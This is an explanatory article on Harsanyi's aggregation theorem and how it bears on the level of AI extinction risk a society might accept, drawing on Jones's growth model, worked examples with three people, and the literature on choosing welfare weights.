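# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and society's tolerance of AI catastrophe risk

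## What does it mean to accept a given chance of AI catastrophe?

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in welfare economics about how a society's preferences should relate to those of its members when outcomes are uncertain. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955. It applies to any choice a group makes under risk, including whether to build AI systems far more capable than today's, which might make people much richer and healthier but might also kill everyone.

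In the simplest version of the choice, a society can either go without advanced AI and keep the gradual improvement that people already expect, or develop it and face some probability of human extinction, with large gains otherwise. To accept a 5% chance of catastrophe is to prefer developing advanced AI when the chance of extinction is 5%. Governments and AI laboratories have not agreed on a common limit for this chance. A joint statement of 9 November 2026, reproduced in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits nine governments and nine companies to a shared framework for managing risk but sets no maximum probability. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

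### Lotteries, utility and risk aversion

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Going ahead with AI at a 5% risk is a lottery with a 95% chance of a good future and a 5% chance of extinction. Going without AI is treated here as a lottery with only one outcome.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to assign numbers to outcomes based on a person's preferences between lotteries. If those preferences meet a few consistency conditions, the numbers can be chosen so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. These numbers are the person's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. One of the conditions, continuity, implies that someone who ranks a good AI future above present life, and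 present life above extinction, will accept some chance of extinction to get the good future, if that chance is small enough. Someone who would refuse any chance of extinction, however small, has no vNM utilities for these three outcomes.

Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to extinction and 100 to a good AI future, and is indifferent between life without AI and a lottery with a 95% chance of the good future and a 5% chance of extinction. The lottery has an expected utility of 95, so life without AI also has a utility of 95. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Doubling all three utilities and adding 10 gives 10, 200 and 210, which represent the same preferences. The numbers represent preferences between lotteries, and it is a separate question whether they also measure how well off the person is.

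A person is risk averse about money if they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. If a coin toss decides whether someone will live on $20,000 or $80,000 a year, the average is $50,000, and a risk-averse person would give up the toss for some sure income below that. Economists often measure the strength of this attitude with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). Someone with γ = 0 values the toss at its full $50,000. With γ = 1 the equivalent sure income is $40,000, with γ = 2 it is $32,000, and with γ = 3 it is about $27,400. γ also determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Each time a person's consumption doubles, the utility of one more dollar falls to half its previous value if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3.

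### The individual cutoff

Give extinction the utility 0, life without AI the utility s, and AI that goes well the utility g, where g is greater than s and s is greater than 0. Let p be the probability of extinction. Going ahead then has the expected utility

p × 0 + (1 − p) × g = (1 − p)g,

and going without has the utility s. The person prefers to go ahead as long as (1 − p)g is greater than s, which is the same as saying that p is less than

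1 − s/g.

This is the individual cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person would still choose to go ahead with AI. With s = 95 and g = 100, the cutoff is 5%. At that risk, 95 out of a hundred equally likely futures bring a gain of 5 each and the other 5 bring a loss of 95 each, so the gains and losses both total 475.

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of s, what the person already has to lose, to g, the gain, so the unit in which someone measures utility does not affect it. To accept a risk of one half, a person must regard the good AI future as twice as far above extinction as life without AI is. Even a very pleasant future may fall well short of that.

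*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) counts as existential risks both extinction and scenarios in which humans survive but are permanently much worse off. If such an outcome has utility e, the cutoff is (g − s)/(g − e). With s = 95 and g = 100 as before, a bad but bearable state at e = 50 would raise the cutoff to 10%, and a state worse than extinction at e = −100 would lower it to 2.5%. From here on, catastrophe means extinction and e is 0.

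### Jones's model

The formula needs values for s and g. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, derived some from standard economic assumptions. He presented the model first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). In later lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), he called the choice "The Oppenheimer Question": if nothing goes wrong, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that it kills everyone.

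Without AI, consumption per person in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and in some versions mortality falls by half. The whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. A planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, gives less weight to later dates, and adopts AI if the expected total is higher than without it. The highest risk the planner accepts is 1 minus the ratio of the two totals, which is the cutoff formula again. Population size cancels out of the ratio, so the same arithmetic fits a single self-interested person who faces the same yearly chance of death and discounts the future at 1% a year.

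Jones had to decide how much a year of life is worth compared with what money buys. The extra pay for which people in the United States accept small risks of death implies a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones set the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption.

With 10% growth and unchanged mortality, the model's cutoff is 35% when γ is 1.01, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. The three cases differ only in γ, which sets the curvature of utility, and in a constant that Jones adjusts to keep the value of a year of life today at six.

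The cause of the fall is a ceiling on utility. The utility of a year at consumption c, where c = 1 is today's average, takes the form

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

When γ is greater than 1, the last term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so u(c) rises towards an upper limit of ū. With γ = 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year at today's living standard then has a utility of 6, and a year of infinite consumption has a utility of 7. On this scale, people already have most of the utility a year of life can offer, and they could lose it. With γ = 3, the limit is only 6.5. With γ = 1.01, it is 106, so growth can add to utility for a very long time before utility comes near the limit. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and has no upper limit.

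For γ = 2, a constant utility of 7 forever would have a present value of 7/0.02 = 350, because time preference and mortality together discount the future at 2% a year. Ordinary growth of 2% a year gives 325 and growth of 10% gives 341.7, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption from the first day would give the full 350 but raise the cutoff only to 7.1%, because ordinary growth alone would bring people most of the way to that ceiling.

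Jones also computed the cutoffs for an AI that halves mortality, so that people live 200 years on average:

| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, halved mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Cautious people would accept more AI risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. Each extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, whereas extra consumption adds only a little to a year that is already good, so the gains from longer life do not run into the ceiling. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units. Someone who expects to die of cancer or heart disease can rationally trade part of that risk for a risk of dying from AI. Consumption growth then hardly matters. With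 γ = 2, halving mortality would give a cutoff of about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. The effect depends on how much the distant future counts, and with less discounting Jones's cutoffs for halved mortality exceed 90%.

The same paper also contains a simpler model, in which AI carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use and society chooses how long to run it. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and brings a total extinction risk of one in three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the best choice is never to start. The one-in-three risk is the amount society would choose in this model, whereas the 35% in the table is the most it would accept in exchange for a fixed benefit.

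Yearly or monthly risks have to be converted to a total risk before they can be compared with a one-time cutoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk from each frontier AI company at, for example, 1% a month. One company at that cap for a year would create a total risk of about 11%, more than twice the model's cutoff for γ = 2 with unchanged mortality.

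### How far to trust the figures

These percentages come from a model, not from asking people how much risk of extinction they would accept. Jones cautions that they are neither predictions nor prescriptions, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Jones's own institute at Stanford. The results also depend heavily on the model's inputs. If a year of life were worth twelve times a year's consumption instead of six, the cutoff for γ = 2 would drop from 4.9% to 2.6%. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones acknowledges may be the best course while the risk can still fall. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) separately examines spending to lower that risk.

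Jones does not appear to have revised the cutoffs since. Slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), still list the 2024 article as a source and give no new cutoffs. In a working paper with the same title, Jones argues that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the economic gains, while the harms may come sooner. Under the 2023 model's assumptions, if 10% growth began 20 years later but the risk still came at the start, the cutoff for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 2.3%. Growiec and Prettner, using a different model with a wider range of disasters, agree that the answer depends on whether utility is bounded. Their planner may prefer to do without transformative AI if the risk of extinction cannot be brought to zero, unless utility is unbounded.

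### Three people

Jones's planner serves a population in which everyone has the same γ, but real people differ. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Risk tolerance also depends on income. With γ = 2, the cutoff in the model is 10% for someone who lives on half of average consumption and 2.4% for someone who lives on twice the average, because the poorer person's utility is further below its ceiling.

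To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine a society of three people who have the same income and the same expectations of AI, namely 10% growth and unchanged mortality. They also agree on the probability of extinction, whatever it is. They differ only in γ:

| | γ | Extinction | Life without AI | AI that goes well | Individual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.01 | 0 | 65 | 100 | 35% |
| Ben | 2 | 0 | 95.1 | 100 | 4.9% |
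| Carla | 3 | 0 | 98.1 | 100 | 1.9% |

Each row has its own arbitrary unit, so the 65 and the 98.1 do not by themselves show that Ana's present life is worse than Carla's.

All three want to go ahead with AI if the risk of extinction is 1%, and none of them does if it is 40%. Between 1.9% and 35% they disagree. For example, only Carla is opposed at 3%, and only Ana is in favour at 10%. Because extinction would strike all of them or none, their society has to choose a single cutoff. A majority vote would set it at 4.9%, giving each person a veto would set it at 1.9%, and averaging their three cutoffs would set it at 13.9%.

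## What does Harsanyi's theorem say, and why is it true?

Majority voting, a veto for each person and averaging give Ana, Ben and Carla three different social cutoffs. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) started from conditions that a society's ranking of lotteries ought to meet, rather than from a voting rule, and worked out which rankings meet them all. In every such ranking, society multiplies each person's vNM utility by a fixed number, adds up the products, and prefers whichever lottery has the higher total.

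### The assumptions and the conclusion

The lotteries in the theorem are over states of the whole society, such as a future in which AI goes well and most of the gains go to one industry. Any two lotteries p and q combine into a third, λp + (1 − λ)q, which leads to p with probability λ (lambda) and to q otherwise. Everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes.

The first assumption is that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) list four axioms in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that someone who ranks lottery p above q, and q above r, also ranks p above r. Continuity rules out refusing every chance of extinction, however small. Independence means that someone who prefers p to q also prefers a lottery that leads to p or r over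 one that leads to q or r, if r has the same probability in both.

Suppose Ben prefers no AI to an AI programme with a 10% risk of extinction, and has to vote before knowing whether a court will take the decision away from the voters. The court steps in with probability one half, and its ruling does not depend on Ben's vote. The vote matters only if the court stays out, in which case Ben prefers no AI. By independence, Ben should vote for no AI, whatever the court might decide.

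The second assumption, social expected utility, is that society's preferences between lotteries obey the same four axioms. "Society" can stand for a parliament, a planner or a single person judging what would be best for everyone.

The third assumption is a Pareto condition, under which society follows its members when they agree. Given the first two assumptions, any version of it in the table below leads to the same formula. Let U₁ to Uₙ be vNM utilities for the n members of society, and W a vNM utility for society itself. Then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ, and a constant b, such that for every lottery p

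W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant has no effect on the ranking. The numbers a₁ to aₙ are the weights, and their signs depend on the version of the Pareto condition:

| Pareto condition | If, between p and q, … | then society … | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | everyone is indifferent | is indifferent | any sign |
| Weak | everyone prefers p | prefers p | none negative, at least one positive |
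| Semistrong | everyone finds p at least as good | finds p at least as good | none negative |
| Strong | everyone finds p at least as good | finds p at least as good, and prefers p if at least one person does | all positive |

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato presents the indifference, semistrong and strong cases as parts of a single theorem. A society that gives everyone a weight of −1 satisfies Pareto indifference, because it is indifferent whenever all its members are, yet it prefers extinction to a good future. The weak condition rules out this society but allows one that gives all the weight to Carla and none to Ana and Ben. Only the strong condition ensures that society gives everyone a positive weight.

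The weak condition leads to the formula only if there is at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way. Present life and extinction are such a pair, since everyone prefers present life. Suppose everyone is indifferent between p and q. If we add a tiny chance of present life to p and the same chance of extinction to q, everyone prefers the first mixture, so society does too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so society cannot rank p below q. The same argument with p and q exchanged shows that society cannot rank q below p. Society must therefore be indifferent between them, as Pareto indifference requires.

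In 1953 Harsanyi proposed a different argument, the impartial observer theorem, in which a person judges social states as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. The 1955 theorem does not use this thought experiment. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, quotes a later passage in which Harsanyi describes the 1955 theorem's philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial".

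### The proof

Take a society of two people, Dora and Emil. Each assigns a utility of 0 to extinction and 1 to life without AI. They can choose between two AI policies, X and Y, and each policy carries a 10% risk of extinction. If X succeeds, most of the gains go to Dora's industry, and Dora has a utility of 1.5 and Emil 1.05. If Y succeeds, Dora has 1.05 and Emil 1.5. Multiplying these numbers by 0.9 gives the expected utilities:

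| Lottery | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 |
| Policy X | 1.35 | 0.945 |
| Policy Y | 0.945 | 1.35 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a point on a map, with Dora's utility running east and Emil's running north. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short proof that amounts to finding the shape of a surface above this map.

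Different lotteries can share a point. If two lotteries do, Dora is indifferent between them and so is Emil, so by Pareto indifference society is indifferent too. The point is therefore all that matters to society's ranking. In symbols,

W(p) = F(U_Dora(p), U_Emil(p))

for some function F. So far F could be almost anything, such as the product of the two utilities or the smaller of them.

Because Dora and Emil maximise expected utility, the point for a mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between the points for those lotteries. A coin toss between X and Y gives Dora ½ × 1.35 + ½ × 0.945 = 1.1475 and Emil the same, so its point is halfway between X and Y. The set of points that correspond to some lottery is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its members.

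Society maximises expected utility as well, so its utility for the toss must be halfway between its utilities for X and Y. The same goes for every other mixture. For any two points u and v in the set,

F(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λF(u) + (1 − λ)F(v).

Most candidates for F fail this test. If society multiplied the two utilities together, X and Y would each score about 1.276, so the toss should also score 1.276, but it would score 1.317. If society used the smaller of the two utilities, X and Y would each score 0.945, but the toss would score 1.1475.

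Now picture F as the height of a surface above the map. Along any straight line the surface climbs or falls at a constant rate, so it cannot bend, and a surface with no bends is a flat plane, possibly tilted. The algebra is short. Choose a point o in the interior of the set and measure heights from there, so that G(v) = F(o + v) − F(o) is the change in height after a step v. A step of zero changes nothing, so G(0) = 0. Mixing the step v with a step of zero gives G(tv) = tG(v) for any t between 0 and 1, and this rule also extends G to steps that would leave the set. Mixing two steps half and half gives G(½v + ½w) = ½G(v) + ½G(w), and doubling both sides gives

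G(v + w) = G(v) + G(w).

Moving d east and e north therefore changes the height by d times the eastward slope plus e times the northward slope. These slopes are the weights on Dora's and Emil's utilities. With more people, the map has more directions, but the argument is the same. If the points all lie on a line or in some other flat slice of the map, the argument works within that slice, but more than one set of slopes will fit.

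The argument requires both Dora's preferences and society's to satisfy expected utility theory. If Dora's violated independence, the toss might not lie halfway between X and Y on the map, and if society's did, the surface could curve.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the sum by a route with less algebra. In a version of their argument, Dora and Emil can each win a prize. In one lottery, a coin decides whether both of them win or neither does. In another, the coin decides which one of them wins. Each person has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto condition society is too. It follows that

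W(both win) + W(neither wins) = W(only Dora wins) + W(only Emil wins).

If W is 0 when neither wins, the social value of both prizes is the value of Dora's prize plus the value of Emil's.

This shorter argument needs outcomes in which one person wins and the other does not. Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, that people's individual fates can occur in any combination. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983 that Harsanyi had not stated it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, because ethical theory can deal with situations that are only logically possible. The assumption is still a problem when the outcome is extinction, because Dora cannot enjoy the benefits of AI in a future where all of humanity, including Emil, has died.

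The theorem does not need the assumption. In *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, Border (1985) proved it geometrically, without Harsanyi's implicit assumptions, and the map argument does not require free recombination either. Coulhon and Mongin also found a mistake in the version of the proof that Harsanyi published in 1977, but the theorem still holds.

The signs of the weights took longer to settle. Harsanyi suggested in 1955 that a stronger Pareto condition would make them positive, but Coulhon and Mongin doubted that this was always true when some people's utilities are combinations of other people's. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, later derived restrictions on the signs from stronger forms of unanimity. Mongin and Pivato now state, without that caveat, that positive weights can always be chosen under the strong condition.

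### When only one set of weights fits

If for each person there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent, then only one set of weights fits a given social ranking, apart from multiplying all the weights by the same positive number. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) call this condition Independent Prospects in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Coulhon and Mongin proved that it holds exactly when nobody's utility is a weighted sum of other people's utilities plus a constant.

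Ana, Ben and Carla do not meet the condition if the only possible outcomes are extinction, life without AI and AI that goes well. Ben's utilities for these are 0, 95.1 and 100. Adding 9.1% of Ana's utilities to 90.9% of Carla's gives the same three numbers. A society that gives all three people a weight of 1 therefore ranks every lottery over these outcomes the same way as a society that gives Ana a weight of 1.09, Carla 1.91 and Ben 0. Adding one more outcome, in which Ben's pay rises and nothing changes for Ana and Carla, would make the two societies' rankings differ.

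Even then, the theorem shows only that any society meeting the conditions ranks lotteries as if it used some set of weights. It does not determine what those weights should be, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. The theorem also applies to one fixed set of individual preferences at a time. Coulhon and Mongin, crediting the economist Amartya Sen, note that the weights could change if people's preferences did. They proved a second version in which the weights stay the same, but it requires a stronger condition that links society's judgments across different sets of individual preferences.

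### Two vetoes and a coin toss

Giving each person a veto is consistent with the weak form of the theorem if there is only one AI policy to consider. With vetoes, Ana, Ben and Carla would together reject any risk above 1.9%, as would a society that gave all the weight to Carla. Vetoes conflict with the theorem when there are several policies that benefit different people.

Dora would accept X at any extinction risk up to 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%, by the formula for the individual cutoff, but Y only up to 1 − 1/1.05, or 4.8%. Emil's cutoffs are the reverse, 4.8% for X and 33% for Y. The actual risk is 10%, so Emil would veto X and Dora would veto Y. A society that honours both vetoes prefers having no AI to having either X or Y.

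Now suppose a coin toss decides between X and Y. The risk of extinction is still 10%, but Dora and Emil each have an expected utility of 1.1475, compared with 1 without AI. Both prefer the toss to no AI, so by the Pareto condition society must prefer it too.

Independence leads to the opposite conclusion. No AI is equivalent to a coin toss that gives no AI on both heads and tails. Society prefers no AI to X, so by independence, replacing no AI with X on heads makes the toss worse. Society also prefers no AI to Y, so replacing no AI with Y on tails makes it worse again. The result is the toss between X and Y, which by transitivity society must rank below no AI.

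A society that keeps both vetoes therefore has to break either Pareto or expected utility. If it breaks Pareto, it refuses a toss that all its members want. If it breaks expected utility's independence axiom, it accepts the toss while rejecting both X and Y. Then if the coin lands heads, society is supposed to carry out X, but it prefers no AI to X, and Emil can still veto X. If the coin lands tails, Dora can veto Y. Unless Dora and Emil can give up their vetoes in advance, the toss they both want never leads to an AI policy. Some critics of the theorem still defend preferring the toss to both X and Y, because the toss gives Dora and Emil an equal chance.

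The example also works without a coin. Suppose there is only one AI programme, and it is equally likely to favour Dora's industry or Emil's. Before anyone knows which, both want to go ahead at a 10% risk of extinction. If a reliable forecast then identifies the favoured industry, the person in the other one will veto the programme. Under a veto rule, the decision therefore depends on whether the forecast arrives before or after the vote, even though the forecast has nothing to do with the risk of extinction.

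Majority voting has the same problem. Suppose three people are considering three AI policies, each with a 10% risk of extinction, which has a utility of 0 for everyone. If a policy succeeds, one person gets a utility of 2 and the other two get 1.05, and a different person gets the 2 under each policy. A majority rejects every policy, because two people expect 0.945 from it and would have 1 without AI. But if they choose one of the policies at random, everyone has an expected utility of (1.8 + 0.945 + 0.945)/3 = 1.23, so all three prefer the random choice to no AI.

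A weighted sum cannot produce this conflict. Compared with no AI, X gives Dora an expected gain of 0.35 and Emil an expected loss of 0.055. Society rejects X only if it gives Emil more than 6.4 times Dora's weight, and it rejects Y only if it gives Dora more than 6.4 times Emil's. These conditions cannot both hold, so at a 10% risk a society with positive weights accepts at least one of the two policies. It can still be cautious at higher risks. If the risk were 25%, Dora and Emil would each expect 0.956 from the toss and refuse it, and a society with equal weights would reject X, Y and the toss without inconsistency.

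### When society respects unanimity only approximately

Real institutions are unlikely to follow their members' unanimous preferences perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) works out what happens to the theorem when institutions only come close. He relaxes the semistrong Pareto condition by a tolerance ε (epsilon), measured on society's utility scale. If everyone finds p at least as good as q, society's utility for q may still exceed its utility for p, but by at most ε.

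The main result is that this relaxed condition holds if and only if some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, plus a constant b, is within ε/2 of society's utility for every lottery. When ε is 0, the two are equal, which is Harsanyi's formula. The bound is ε/2 because the gap between society's utility and the best weighted sum can vary by up to ε across lotteries, and choosing b to centre that gap on zero leaves an error of at most ε/2 in either direction.

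Suppose that every citizen has a cutoff of 5%, but the government would go ahead with AI at any risk up to 7%. On a scale where extinction is 0 and AI that goes well is 1, life without AI has a utility of 0.95 for each citizen and 0.93 for the government. The largest violation of unanimity is in the choice between no AI and AI with a 5% risk. Every citizen is indifferent, while the government assigns 0.95 to AI and 0.93 to no AI. So ε is 0.02, and some weighted sum must lie within 0.01 of the government's utility for every outcome. The citizens' shared utility does so if it is lowered by 0.01. Extinction, no AI and AI that goes well then have utilities of −0.01, 0.94 and 0.99, compared with the government's 0, 0.93 and 1. No weighted sum comes closer. Nascimento proved that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half the largest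 violation.

With an error of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this government accepts two-fifths more extinction risk than any of its citizens would. Life without AI and AI that goes well are only 0.05 apart on the citizens' scale, so a small change in either utility changes the cutoff for acceptable risk a lot. Nascimento's theorem keeps society's utilities close to a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities, but the risk society accepts can still differ by a large proportion.

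The result also lets us measure how far a society with two vetoes departs from unanimity. Dora and Emil would each accept the coin toss at any extinction risk up to 21.6%. Suppose society obeys expected utility, honours both vetoes at a 10% risk, and assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to no AI. Then its utility for X and for Y is at most 1, and its utility for the toss at a 21.6% risk is at most 0.87. Dora and Emil are both indifferent between that toss and no AI, so society departs from their unanimous judgment by at least 0.13, about an eighth of the difference in utility between extinction and no AI. Allowing small departures from unanimity therefore does not reconcile the vetoes with the theorem.

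The theorem restricts society's ranking only if ε is smaller than the whole range of society's utility, because with a larger tolerance any ranking would pass. Strictly positive weights are also harder to guarantee than in the exact case. Nascimento gives an example in which an approximate form of strong Pareto holds but every positive weight makes the error too large, and guarantees positive weights only under a stronger condition. Nascimento assumes throughout that individuals and society obey expected utility exactly, so the result does not cover a society that violates independence slightly, for instance by placing a small value on the fairness of the toss.

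## What acceptable risk follows when people's tolerances differ?

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a short formula for the highest extinction risk a society may accept. Extinction has a utility of 0 for everyone, so it adds nothing to the social sum, whatever the weights. This limit therefore depends only on the weighted total utilities of life without AI and of AI that goes well.

### The social cutoff

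As before, person i assigns 0 to extinction, sᵢ to life without AI and gᵢ to AI that goes well. Society multiplies these utilities by the person's welfare weight aᵢ, a positive number. The social total without AI is

S = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ,

and the total if AI goes well is

G = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ.

If the risk of extinction is p, going ahead has an expected total of p × 0 + (1 − p)G. Society prefers this to S as long as p is less than

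1 − S/G.

This is the social cutoff. It has the same form as the individual cutoff, with weighted totals in place of one person's utilities.

A little algebra shows how it depends on the individual cutoffs. Write cᵢ for person i's cutoff, 1 − sᵢ/gᵢ. Then gᵢ − sᵢ equals gᵢcᵢ, and the social cutoff becomes

(G − S)/G = (a₁g₁c₁ + a₂g₂c₂ + … + aₙgₙcₙ) / (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ).

The social cutoff is a weighted average of the individual cutoffs, in which each person's share is proportional to aᵢgᵢ, their welfare weight times their utility if AI goes well. The shares are positive and add up to 1, so the social cutoff lies between the lowest and highest individual cutoffs. If everyone's cutoff is 5%, society's is also 5%, whatever the weights.

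The share depends on gᵢ as well as aᵢ because a welfare weight has meaning only relative to the unit of the utility it multiplies. Doubling all of Ana's utilities and halving Ana's weight changes none of the products in the formula.

The formula also treats AI as a single choice with a single total risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) warns against applying a cutoff separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. At 13.9% per release, five releases would be enough.

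### The answer for Ana, Ben and Carla

Ana, Ben and Carla have individual cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%. To find their social cutoff, we have to decide how a unit of Ana's utility compares with a unit of Ben's or Carla's. One way is to let AI that goes well count as 1 for each of them. Life without AI then counts as 0.65 for Ana, 0.951 for Ben and 0.981 for Carla, and the social cutoff is

1 − (0.65 + 0.951 + 0.981)/3 = 13.9%,

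which is the plain mean of the three cutoffs.

Another way is to count life without AI as 1 for each person, on the grounds that nobody's present life should count for more than anyone else's. AI that goes well then counts as 1/0.65 = 1.54 for Ana, 1.05 for Ben and 1.02 for Carla. The social cutoff rises to 16.9%, because Ana now has more to gain than the others and all three have the same amount to lose.

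We could also let the gain from AI count as 1 for each person. Carla accepts only a 1.9% risk for that gain, so her present life must count as about 52, while Ana's counts as less than 2. Carla's potential loss makes up most of the total loss, so the social cutoff is only 4.0%.

| What counts equally for everyone | Ana's share | Ben's share | Carla's share | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that goes well, compared with extinction | 33% | 33% | 33% | 13.9% |
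| Life without AI, compared with extinction | 43% | 29% | 28% | 16.9% |
| AI that goes well, compared with life without AI | 4% | 27% | 69% | 4.0% |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Each row treats the three people equally in some respect, yet the highest cutoff is more than four times the lowest.

Unequal weights widen the range further. If AI that goes well counts as 1 for everyone, a society that gives Ana a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 has a cutoff of 34.4%. Giving the weight of 100 to Carla instead lowers the cutoff to 2.3%. Any number strictly between 1.9% and 35% is the social cutoff for some set of positive weights. Harsanyi's conditions rule out none of these cutoffs, because every ranking by positive weights satisfies strong Pareto, as Hosoya proved in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023).

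The choice of scale matters less when people's cutoffs are closer together. In the version of Jones's model in which AI also halves mortality, the individual cutoffs are 57.2%, 29.0% and 26.5%. The three ways of equalising give social cutoffs of about 38%, 41% and 33%.

### What could settle the weights

If people maximize expected utility, more information about how they choose between lotteries would not settle the weights, because those choices leave the unit of each person's utility arbitrary. Mononen makes this point about Harsanyi's theorem in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, and shows that both weights and utilities can often be identified when people depart from expected utility. Under expected utility, setting the weights requires a further principle.

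Peitler and Schlag propose a rule for combining people's preferences. They start from the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no such rule can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. They keep the expected-utility axioms and strong Pareto, and add anonymity, which means that society's ranking stays the same if people swap preferences. They then relax one of two further conditions: that society must ignore preferences about unavailable options, or that removing an option must not change how society ranks the rest. Relaxing either one leads to a form of relative utilitarianism, which gives each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities with equal weights. For Ana, Ben and Carla, the worst outcome is extinction and the best is AI that goes well, so the social cutoff is 13.9%.

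Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, derive the same rule from a condition about pairs of people. If one person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly as strongly as another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. They measure the strength of a preference by the equivalent increase in the person's chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst. On this measure, Ana's preference for a sure good AI future over life without AI has a strength of 35 percentage points, and Carla's 1.9. They acknowledge that using this measure to compare people is an ethical judgment. It treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

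The answer also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Adding an alternative makes no difference if everyone ranks it between extinction and AI that goes well. But suppose we add Jones's scenario of immediate infinite consumption. Ana values that future so highly that, on a scale where it counts as 1, AI with 10% growth counts as only 0.10. For Ben and Carla, who are already near the ceiling of their utility, AI with 10% growth counts as 0.98 and 0.99. Ana's share of the average shrinks to about 5%, so society accepts less risk for AI with 10% growth. The cutoff falls from 13.9% to 4.9%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three outcomes.

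A list can also be too short. If its only entries are "go without AI" and "go ahead at a 10% risk", each person gives 1 to the entry they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding up the numbers is the same as counting votes.

Peitler and Schlag argue that some dependence on context is desirable because other possibilities help show how much each person has at stake. They criticise a rival approach for letting a planner justify nearly any decision by handpicking the relevant outcomes. Their own rule limits this by using only feasible alternatives, or those possible in the setting. But people disagree about which futures are possible with AI, so a planner could still handpick the outcomes.

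In practice, the people who decide may not use any such principle. Growiec and Prettner note that a few individuals with exceptionally low risk aversion may decide whether to deploy transformative AI. If those individuals all resembled Ana and considered only their own preferences, the effective cutoff would be 35%.

### When two people out of three object

Someone at an AI laboratory may give a 10% chance of catastrophe to express great uncertainty about a new technology. Almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ben and Carla would not tolerate it from AI either, but society goes ahead under two of the three scales in the table.

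If AI that goes well has a utility of 100 for everyone, going ahead at a 10% risk has an expected utility of 90 for each person. Compared with life without AI, Ana gains 25, Ben loses 5.1 and Carla loses 8.1, for a total gain of 11.8. Society would refuse only if it gave Ana less than about 53% of the weight it gave each of the others. Ana's weight is that low on the third scale in the table, where the cutoff of 4.0% rules the programme out.

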